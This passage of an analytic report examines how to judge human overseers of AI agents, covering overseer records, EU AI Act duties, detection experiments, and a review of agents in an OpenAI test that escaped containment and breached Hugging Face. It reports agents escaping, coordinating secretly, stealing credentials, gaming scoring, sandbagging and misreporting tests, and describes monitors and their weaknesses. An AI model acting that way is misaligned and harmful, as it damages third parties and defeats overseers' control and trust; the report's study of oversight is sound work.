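| What the screen displayed and what the person opened | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
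| Alert delivery times and time spent on approvals | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |
| The overseer's other tasks and instructions | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted |

These omissions are reasonable given the purposes of the three papers. They become a problem if an investigator judges the overseer's behaviour from a log designed to explain the agent's.

### A minimum record of the overseer's side

The following list is derived from the method by asking what records an investigator would need to follow a sign of failure from the log to the overseer's response. It is not a published standard.

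| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The rendered screen, meaning the page as the overseer's device displayed it, and the version of the interface | Whether the sign was displayed, and in what form |
| What the overseer expanded or scrolled into view | Whether they could have looked at it |
| When each alert was sent, delivered, displayed and dismissed | How long they had to act |
| When each approval prompt appeared, and when they answered it | Whether they had time to read it |
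| Other agents, prompts and tasks they were handling | How much attention they could have given it |
| The instructions and training they had received | What they were looking for, and whether they could have understood the sign |

Investigators can recompute a page, much as the BEA did with the Air France displays, if they have the interface version, the data it received, the window size and a list of what the overseer opened. They may therefore not need an image of every screen, but an image saved at each approval and alert would let them check the recomputed page at the moments that matter most.

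Like gaze data, this record is better evidence of what the overseer did not see than of what they noticed. If a line never scrolled into view and did not appear anywhere else, the overseer could not have read it.

Approval times can show that an overseer had too little time to read a prompt, but not that the overseer read it. At 240 words a minute, a 180-word prompt takes 45 seconds to read. An overseer who approves it after four seconds has had time to read about 16 words. One who approves it after two minutes may have read it carefully or may have been doing something else. An investigator should also check how many prompts the overseer received that day. Reading 300 prompts of this length would have taken three hours and 45 minutes.

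### Privacy, storage and surveillance

Storage is the easiest burden to estimate. If a recorder saves a 200-kilobyte image every 15 seconds, an eight-hour shift produces 1,920 images, or about 384 megabytes. Over six months of about 125 shifts, each overseer's images would take up 48 gigabytes. If the recorder saved an image only at each approval or alert, and a shift had 60 of these, the images would take up 12 megabytes a shift, or 1.5 gigabytes over six months. A list of clicks and times would take up much less space than either.

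The privacy risk is harder to reduce, because an overseer's screen may show customers' details, private messages or passwords. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence an organisation preserves from the smaller part it discloses in a report. Kirgis and colleagues suggest redacting logs and restricting who can see the originals. An employer could apply both ideas to screen images, and delete the images after a month unless someone had reported an incident. But the employer would then lose the evidence of any failure that took longer to discover.

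The record would also show in detail how each overseer works. A manager could use it to rank staff by how quickly they answer prompts, which would encourage staff to approve without reading. If managers rewarded slowness instead, staff could leave prompts open while doing something else. Either use would make the monitoring more intrusive and the approval times less reliable as evidence. Pilots' unions raise a similar objection to cockpit cameras, and an overseer at a desk could be monitored this way all day.

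Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation rules that require people to report incidents but also require that names be removed and that those who report not be punished. An employer could similarly use overseer records only for investigations, not for routine performance reviews. Overseers would have to trust this promise, and it would be more credible if someone outside their line of management controlled access to the records.

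Keeping no record also does harm, and much of it may fall on overseers. After a failure, the reviewer can easily find the fatal step in a complete log, while the overseer can only say that the screen did not show it. For agents that can do serious damage, a good compromise would be to record clicks, times and workload by default, and to save screen images at approvals and alerts. Continuous screen recording is much harder to justify, and this minimum record does not require filming the overseer's face.

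An organisation should store all the records it keeps where the agent cannot change them. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an agent may manipulate logs to hide what it did if somebody has programmed or compromised it to do so.

### The agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many AI agents write out reasoning before they act, and investigators can sometimes find an explanation in this text. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning contained a plan to cheat by skipping the checks on its code. Kirgis and colleagues cite another test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly, because doing too well would bring a penalty.

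But the text can also be unfaithful, meaning it does not reflect what produced the action. As evidence, Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023). In some of these, the researchers gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A, but their written explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the pattern.

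If an agent writes down a plan to cheat and then carries it out, the text is fairly strong evidence that the agent planned to cheat, because its actions match what it wrote. Innocent reasoning is weaker evidence that the agent had no such plan. It is weaker still if the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, since Ezell and colleagues report that this can lead models to hide undesirable behaviour. Investigators should ask the developer whether it did so.

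Investigators can also test an explanation by running the agent again. Suppose an agent wrote in its reasoning that it deleted a folder because a note in the folder contained an instruction to do so. Investigators could run the task 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent deletes the folder in 15 runs with the note and 14 without, the note probably was not the main reason. Investigators need the same model version, inputs and settings for this test, which is one reason to keep the system information that Ezell and colleagues list.

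The agent's reasoning text also matters in a review of human oversight because the overseer may have read it. If the agent wrote "I have backed up the database" when no backup existed, that false statement may explain why the overseer approved the next step. The valve light at Three Mile Island similarly misled operators because it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. Some interfaces show a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, so investigators need both versions. They cannot fault an overseer who saw only the summary for missing a suspicious sentence that it left out.

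### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logging, human oversight and incident reports, but most apply only to "high-risk" systems. Whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on what it is for. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) lists sifting job applications and managing staff performance as high-risk uses, so an employer who used an AI agent to score its overseers could come under these rules. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission, having a person involved does not change the classification. An agent that only writes ordinary software would usually not be high-risk.

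In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the duties. In the table, a provider is an organisation that develops a system or has one developed, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

| Duty | Who | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system able to log events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | Same dates |
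| Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14) | Provider | Same dates |
| Assign oversight to competent people (Article 26) | Deployer | Same dates |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026, but sources disagree |

According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the 2027 date covers uses that the Act lists in an annex, such as employment, and the 2028 date covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Most systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

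Sources disagree about when incident reporting starts because the amendment postponed the requirements in Chapter III of the Act, but Article 73 is in a later chapter. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore give 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, gives the two later dates. The wording supports the earlier date. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so the reporting duty may have little practical effect until they apply.

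Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

None of these rules expressly requires a record of what the overseer saw. Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor how the system is working. A regulator could read that as including alerts and approvals, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not prescribe specific fields even for the agent's use of tools. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face recognition, the logs must name the people who checked a match but need not show what was on their screens. Article 14 requires the system's design to include tools that let an overseer interpret its output and stop it, but it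 does not require records.

Technical standards could fill the gap, because a system that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. By October 2026 only one of these standards had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the European Parliament keeps up to date.

The Digital Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over certain systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect the company's premises, ask staff for explanations and order the company to retain data. It could use these powers to preserve existing screen records, but if the company kept none, investigators would have to recompute what the screen showed and rely on the overseer's memory.

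## Experiments on how people miss errors in an AI agent's work

If an organisation kept no record of an overseer's screen, investigators can still learn from experiments in which researchers recorded both the agent's work and the person's checks. These experiments show how often people who did not know the outcome detected errors, and some also show where detection failed.

### Where detection fails

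Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. In each task, an AI agent wrote a Python function, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reread the requirements. The code also had to pass automatic checks, and the instructions explained that these covered only basic functionality.

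For each participant, the agent wrote two correct functions, two that visibly failed the checks, and two with a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed them. The researchers logged what participants did, tracked their gaze with smart glasses, and recorded their heart activity and breathing with a watch.

Of the 72 silent-defect cases, 71 had usable results, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of those (39%). The table follows the 71 cases through the stages the researchers identified.

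| Stage | Cases that reached it | Share of the previous stage | What happened in the other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | | |
| Did some extra checking | 65 | 92% | 6 relied on the automatic checks |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% | 23 made only general checks, 2 fixed the defect by another route |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 88% | 5 looked for a different problem |
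| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% | 4 did not manage to fix it |

More than half of the 43 failures came from the 23 cases of general checking, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. A participant could run the code on a cancelled charge and get the right answer. To find the bug, they had to enter something like a $20 charge and a $20 refund and notice that the total was $20 instead of zero.

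If investigators had screen recordings of the 43 failures, they could divide the failures into three groups. In 34 cases, the participant never produced output that revealed the defect, and a reviewer would probably call it "not observable". In five, output revealing the defect was on the screen but the participant did not recognise it, so a reviewer would call the defect "observable but missed". In the other four, the participant detected the defect but could not fix it.

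"Not observable" may be too generous for some of the 34. Every participant had access to the faulty code, and an overseer can often reveal a sign of failure by running the right test. The sign may therefore have been missing from the screen because of how the overseer checked. The investigator still has to determine whether a competent person would have read the faulty line or run that test, and the answer varied greatly between tasks.

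| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Mean confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.1 |
| Report each machine's current status | Used the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.0 |
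| Put a waiting list in order | Used a member's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.3 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capital letters | Separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.8 |
| Work out members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.5 |

With 12 people, the 95% confidence interval for the hardest defect runs from almost zero to 38%, and for the easiest from 43% to 95%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to any particular failure. The researchers did not see this difference when they piloted the tasks, which suggests that reviewers may misjudge how easy a defect was to find if they rely on a description of it.

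More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. An investigator should therefore choose a reference observer whose skill in the work itself matches the overseer's, and not assume that someone who uses agents every day is better at checking them.

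### Confidence, gaze and time as evidence

When participants failed to fix a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Even if an overseer honestly says "I was sure it was fine", this is poor evidence that the work would have looked fine to a careful observer. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) found a similar problem among 86 programmers judging AI-written statements about what code does. They were right about 74% of the correct statements and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

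Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. They gave these ratings before learning the results, whereas an overseer interviewed after an accident already knows the outcome.

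Gaze did not reliably distinguish successes from failures. Across all participants, successful cases had fewer fixations per minute than unsuccessful ones (147 against 167), but the 16 people with one success and one failure had about seven more per minute in their successful case. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish the outcomes either. The gaze measures only described general eye movement, and the researchers did not report whether participants had looked at the faulty line. The result therefore does not rule out using gaze as evidence of whether someone looked at a particular sign of failure, as crash investigators might.

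Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the code rather than checking it. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect, about 62% compared with 43%. A reviewer who counts keystrokes could mistake careful reading for inactivity, though a pause in typing can also mean the person was away.

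### Effects of recent experience

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% afterwards. The share who did extra checking barely changed, but more participants checked risks specific to the task, and more recognised the defect. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Still, an overseer who is never told which accepted work turned out to be wrong is probably more like a participant before feedback. Investigators who test other people after giving them feedback may therefore hold that overseer to too high a standard.

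A visible failure may also make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so the effect is uncertain, but it is still a reason for investigators to check how the agent performed just before the failure they are reviewing.

These percentages don't measure detection rates in real software work, because the tasks were short and the researchers had planted the defects. Two-thirds of the functions were faulty, which gave participants more reason for suspicion than most overseers have. But nothing serious depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The ways checking failed are more likely to carry over to real work than the rates are.

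### Errors in the trace

A programmer can test code by running it, but people who supervise a web agent often rely more on its trace, which may be long and mostly irrelevant to the result. *HANSEL* (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run held evidence needed to check the answer.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that works in a web browser. Its trace lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. A second panel shows the browser live while the agent works.

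In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices.

The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. The trace incorrectly listed three items in the cart, and the participant read, understood and believed it. The browser correctly showed only two. A reviewer who consulted only the agent's log could make the same mistake. To notice the discrepancy, the participant had to compare the trace with the browser while other tasks were running. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested a similar split screen. Eight participants described switching between the agent's text and the live browser, and often missing actions because the screen changed too quickly.

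In the aquarium task, the agent tried six times to find the youth price, failed, and then estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the system prompted them and one because they happened to be watching.

Most of the failed recipe searches had a different cause. The agent had not scrolled down to the website's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible. A trace lists what the agent did, so it usually has no entry for a section the agent never read. To detect this kind of error, an overseer has to know what a complete search would have included.

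### Why a better display did not catch more errors

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter ways to present a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

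People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. But an agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a flowchart that shows mostly the plan can hide the error.

The third study combined the checklist with the full trace and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned display. Half of the answers were wrong. The table includes counts calculated from the paper's averages.

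| Result | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The redesigned display helped people find the relevant evidence sooner, but they caught exactly as many wrong answers as before. Their accuracy improved slightly, only because they rejected fewer correct answers.

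One likely reason is that the checklist repeated the agent's mistakes. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark beside that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these marks may also have made people more confident. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. The study was also too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy.

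Better displays can help people find something they are looking for. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, and a redesigned trace raised their accuracy from 80% to 93%. The questions told them what to look for. A reviewer who knows how a run ended has the same advantage, so a display that works well in the review may have been much less useful to the overseer.

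### How developers oversee agents at work

Laboratory participants have to judge the agent's work because the researchers ask them to. To find out what people do in their jobs, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They identified four kinds of oversight: setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, monitoring the agent as it works, and reviewing the result.

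The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. They usually divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, then reviewed the output. They sometimes relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Similarly, 11 of the 12 participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reported switching to other work while waiting for an agent. People may therefore be unlikely to see a sign of trouble that appears only in the live trace, even if they review the result carefully.

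The developers also used shortcuts when they reviewed the result:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they were working on something unfamiliar.

One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". A log could show that this person had opened all the code, but not whether they could judge it. How closely developers supervised agents also depended on the job. One developer approved every line of serious work, while others let agents run freely on prototypes.

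In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 real coding sessions and showed why an agent's plan is a risky substitute for its log. In sessions where the agent stated a plan, it abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the agent's closing report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. On average, agents mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions in these reports. In one report, the agent stated that all tests had passed, although the log contained no test run.

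A reviewer cannot argue that a report should have alerted the overseer just because it was brief. Half of the sessions had 59 or more actions, and nobody would want a report that listed them all. Reports were also only slightly less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The interviews also suggest that investigators should start the timeline before the agent begins work. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete. If an overseer could have set such a limit and did not, that may matter more than whether they could have spotted the deletion later. This evidence is limited because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all were describing their own behaviour. They also mostly described small tasks in mid-2025, so people may supervise longer runs differently.

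### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that supervising agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well. As agents do more of the work, people get less practice at it and become less able to judge the results. They also receive so many requests for approval that they stop reading them closely. If developers then treat approval as a sign of success in training, agents may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make errors harder to notice.

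Research on older forms of automation supports the concern about lost skills. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives some support to the concern about approvals, since it suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. The effect on training is more speculative, and the paper presents it as a potential feedback loop. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that inaccurate reports by agents made up a growing share of the problems developers objected to in 20,574 sessions. But the overall rate of problems fell, so the growing share does not prove that inaccurate reports became more common, or that training on approvals caused them.

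In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who often delegated work to agents were no worse at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. This is weak evidence against the idea that using agents quickly makes people worse at checking agents' work, because the frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with. Following the same people for months would be a stronger test.

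Critics could reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* answers that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions. That difference makes adaptation harder but does not rule it out. Participants in the programming experiment improved after feedback, which suggests that people can learn to check better when they find out what they missed.

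The paper recommends planting known errors in an agent's output during ordinary work to see whether overseers catch them, much as airports test their screeners. Employers could misuse the results, as they could any record of how overseers work, but the results could also protect an overseer after an incident. If a team had caught only two of ten similar planted errors the month before, the employer would have had reason to doubt that human review would catch the real one. The planted errors would need to resemble the actual failure closely, because detection varied so much between defects in the programming experiment.

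## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident reviewed by this method

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left a detailed record of what they did. OpenAI has published much less about what its staff saw and when, which makes it hard to judge whether the staff should have stopped the attack.

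According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store on OpenAI's internal network. They used it to leave messages for one another and exploited flaws in it to get online. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

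METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a separate study by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, so they could make those answers look legitimate.

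The tests involved tens of thousands of agents, too many for anyone to watch individually. The overseers were the researchers running the tests, the security responders on call, and the leaders in charge of incident response. Each group may have known different things.

### What staff knew at five points

The table applies the method to five points at which OpenAI's staff might have acted. All times are in UTC.

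| Point | What the records contain | Who saw it | What it could have meant then | What staff could do | Is a verdict possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents' messages in Artifactory, requests to outside websites | An internal team noticed both kinds of activity | Odd behaviour in one run, or a hole in the isolation | Report it, close the route, pause the run | They noticed. OpenAI does not say whom they told |
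| 27 June | A port sweep (checking a network for open services) and the message board | On-call responders, after an alert | A hacking test behaving like one, or agents getting out | Stop the test | They noticed. The reasons for continuing are unpublished |
| 4–7 July | An outage, then signs that agents had administrator access | Responders; leaders knew only part of it | A flaw to patch, or a group of agents that would find the next flaw | Keep the tests suspended | In part: OpenAI had information that its leaders lacked |
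| 8–13 July | Messages, reasoning text, outgoing requests, the attack itself | Nobody, as far as OpenAI's report describes | Clear to anyone who read the reasoning text | Stop the tests before 04:38 on 11 July | The evidence was available, but nothing shows that it reached staff |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory | Responders, after an alert at 12:03 | An intrusion into OpenAI's systems, with no visible link to Hugging Face | Stop the tests | They noticed. The delay is known, but not the reason for it |

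OpenAI's report covers the first sighting, in late May, in one sentence. Agents first reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory on 26 May. On the same day, other agents went online through a web cache that OpenAI provided for some runs. Someone who saw an agent online therefore had to know that run's permissions to tell whether the access was allowed. The report describes the access the team saw as "disallowed", but does not make clear whether the team recognised this at the time or investigators established it later.

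On 27 June, the responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The message board was detectable, since they found it, so the dispute is about whether a competent responder would have understood how serious it was.

The responders' advice may have an innocent explanation. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so the responders might have expected some scanning and thought the agents were still contained. They may also have missed the most serious activity. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory at 20:15 the evening before, and by 20:37 had created two accounts with administrator powers. Anyone who opened the list of users could have seen those accounts, but OpenAI reports finding an unauthorised user only on 5 July. If the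 responders had seen the accounts on 27 June, their advice would be much harder to defend. To judge the advice fairly, a reviewer would need to know what the responders had on screen, what rules they had for stopping a test, and who made the final decision.

Heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July. The next day, responders found the unauthorised user and other signs of administrator access. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the system and blocked the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July.

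The best-supported criticism of OpenAI as an organisation is that its leaders were unaware of what its responders had found. The responders had identified the message board eight days before the investigation of the outage, but the report states that neither the board's existence nor the significance of the agents' communication was apparent to the leaders responsible for detection and response. Similarly, the lookouts on the Royal Majesty told the second officer about the lights, but nobody told the master. A leader who knew only about the administrator access could reasonably have treated it as a flaw to patch. If that leader had also known that the agents were sharing techniques, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another flaw.

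In the first results after the rebuild, on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new Artifactory failed. If staff saw these failures, they also had some evidence that the repair worked. The report does not say whether staff saw them or who approved the restart. An agent was online again by 00:06 on 8 July, about three hours after the earliest run in METR's collection began.

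**8–13 July.** OpenAI could have prevented the breach by stopping the tests before 04:38 on 11 July, when data from a Hugging Face server was first disclosed. That left just over three days from the start of 8 July. Some of the evidence was obvious. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and no team of people could have read them as the tests ran. Staff would have needed an automated monitor, but OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on internal coding work instead of research tests like these.

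Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut off the agents' access by 13 July, but its staff are not a fair reference observer for OpenAI's staff. Hugging Face's staff were looking at production servers, where such activity was abnormal, while OpenAI's were responsible for a test in which agents were meant to attack things.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs but does not know why, and OpenAI's report does not explain it. If a person at OpenAI stopped them, a reviewer would want to know what that person had seen. If the cause was a scheduled shutdown or a technical fault, the event is no evidence that anyone had noticed the attack.

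On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. This enquiry is better evidence of what staff believed than anything they said later, because they made it before they knew the answer. It suggests that the people handling it did not suspect their own agents, though others at OpenAI may have known more.

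The alert at 12:03 on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. By then agents had read 956 stored secrets, at 14:43 according to OpenAI's timeline. A faster response might have prevented that, but not the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days earlier. OpenAI found evidence of the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day.

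The 27 June alert, the 4 July outage, the start of the breach on 11 July and the 19 July alert all fell on weekends, and 4 July is a public holiday in the United States. The last alert came at about five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The on-call staff may have been elsewhere, but a reviewer should also find out how many people were working at these times and what else they were handling.

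OpenAI's report ends with a timeline of key events, most of them actions by agents. It gives the minute at which agents created an administrator account but omits the events that matter most for judging the staff, which are the late-May sighting, the 27 June alert and the 7 July decision to restart. The report also contains almost no information about the overseers, such as what their screens showed or how long they spent on an alert. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report also omits the agents' prompt. METR reports that the instructions required agents to use only the intended flaw, but the exact wording would help show what staff expected the agents to do.

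Choosing events with hindsight affects the agents' side of the timeline too. OpenAI lists the first write to the rebuilt message board at 16:01 on 8 July. METR's account puts the first message on the main board at about 23:00, roughly seven hours after the same agent discovered that it could create directories there and began testing this. The 16:01 entry is therefore probably one of those tests, and only someone who knows what the agents built later would see it as the start of a message board.

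### What OpenAI concedes about the early signals

OpenAI writes that "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Press accounts made this claim stronger. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* quotes the sentence accurately, but its headline replaces an earlier response with prevention. The article also states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. One team knew, but that doesn't mean the people who approved the July tests did.

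Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. "Missed" does not fit 27 June, when responders investigated the alert and identified the message board. "Failed to act on" is closer, but it implies that they should have acted, which a reviewer has to determine.

OpenAI's sentence is cautiously worded, but it has the weakness that Dekker finds in lists of what people could have done. It does not identify the signals, describe the response they could have triggered, or estimate how likely a competent person was to respond that way. It shows that relevant information existed before the attack, but it does not establish whether any particular person was careless.

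An earlier response might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI responded on 5 and 6 July with a rebuild and several new restrictions, but agents were back online two days later. A similar repair in late May or on 27 June might have failed in the same way. Earlier action would have been most likely to prevent the breach if OpenAI had suspended the tests until someone understood how the agents were cooperating.

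OpenAI could review the 27 June decision by giving experienced outside responders, blind to the outcome, a disguised version of the material its own staff had. If 18 of 20 chose to stop the test, the advice to continue would look poor. If only five did, most of the criticism should fall on the guidance that responders were given.

### Whether production safeguards would have detected the attack

OpenAI also argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The claim covers several systems, and the evidence for each has a different weakness.

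One system detects dangerous cybersecurity requests and blocks them. OpenAI states that this system would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym responses, which is plausible because the test asks for working attacks on software. But if a system flags ordinary ExploitGym work, staff cannot use its flags to tell which runs have gone wrong. OpenAI had left such safeguards off because they would have interfered with the measurement.

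Product instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds are meant to prevent bad behaviour, so they would not have alerted anyone. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using a product's software and instructions could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure more than 100-fold. But with tens of thousands of agents, a few might still have tried, and one that succeeded could have told the others how.

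The evidence is more relevant for "auto-review", in which a second model checks actions that need special permissions. OpenAI ran it on runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. The report does not say how many runs OpenAI tested or how it chose them. It also omits how often auto-review flags harmless actions, and this matters a great deal over a long run. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000, and each error is independent. An agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions would then trigger at least one false flag with a probability of

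1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

Nearly every well-behaved run would produce an alert, so staff would have to judge from the number or seriousness of the flags.

OpenAI's strongest claim is that the monitor it deployed after the incident, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, leaving ample time to stop the tests. But OpenAI built or expanded this monitor after learning what the agents had done. It also says it used hindsight to make its retrospective reviews better at finding the behaviours in this incident. If the monitor benefited from the same work, its success on these transcripts is a poor guide to how well it would catch an unfamiliar problem. A better test would use incidents that nobody consulted while developing the monitor.

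None of these results shows what the staff on duty could have noticed, because none of the systems was showing them anything about these tests. The results are better evidence about the people who designed the tests. Blocking dangerous requests would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not have, and OpenAI could have run one, at least in principle. Its report does not explain why its monitoring of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests.

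More alerts would not necessarily have changed the outcome either. On 27 June an alert did reach people, who investigated it, found the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects paged staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under this rule, the 27 June responders would probably have had to pause the test, since what they found was real. The rule makes pauses easier to justify but leads to more interruptions.

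The published reports do not contain the data needed to estimate that cost or to judge the earlier decisions:

- how many alerts the security tool raised in the research environment before 27 June, and how many were serious;
- how often a normal ExploitGym run sets off a port-sweep alert;
- how often auto-review flags runs in which the agent stays within bounds;
- how many pages the new monitor sends each week, and how many turn out to be false.

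The first two matter most for the on-call staff. Ignoring a port-sweep alert would be hard to excuse if the tool raised only one a year. But if hacking tests set it off every day, the responders had good reason to expect another harmless alert. That would still not account for the message board once they had found it.

### How METR and Redwood Research investigated

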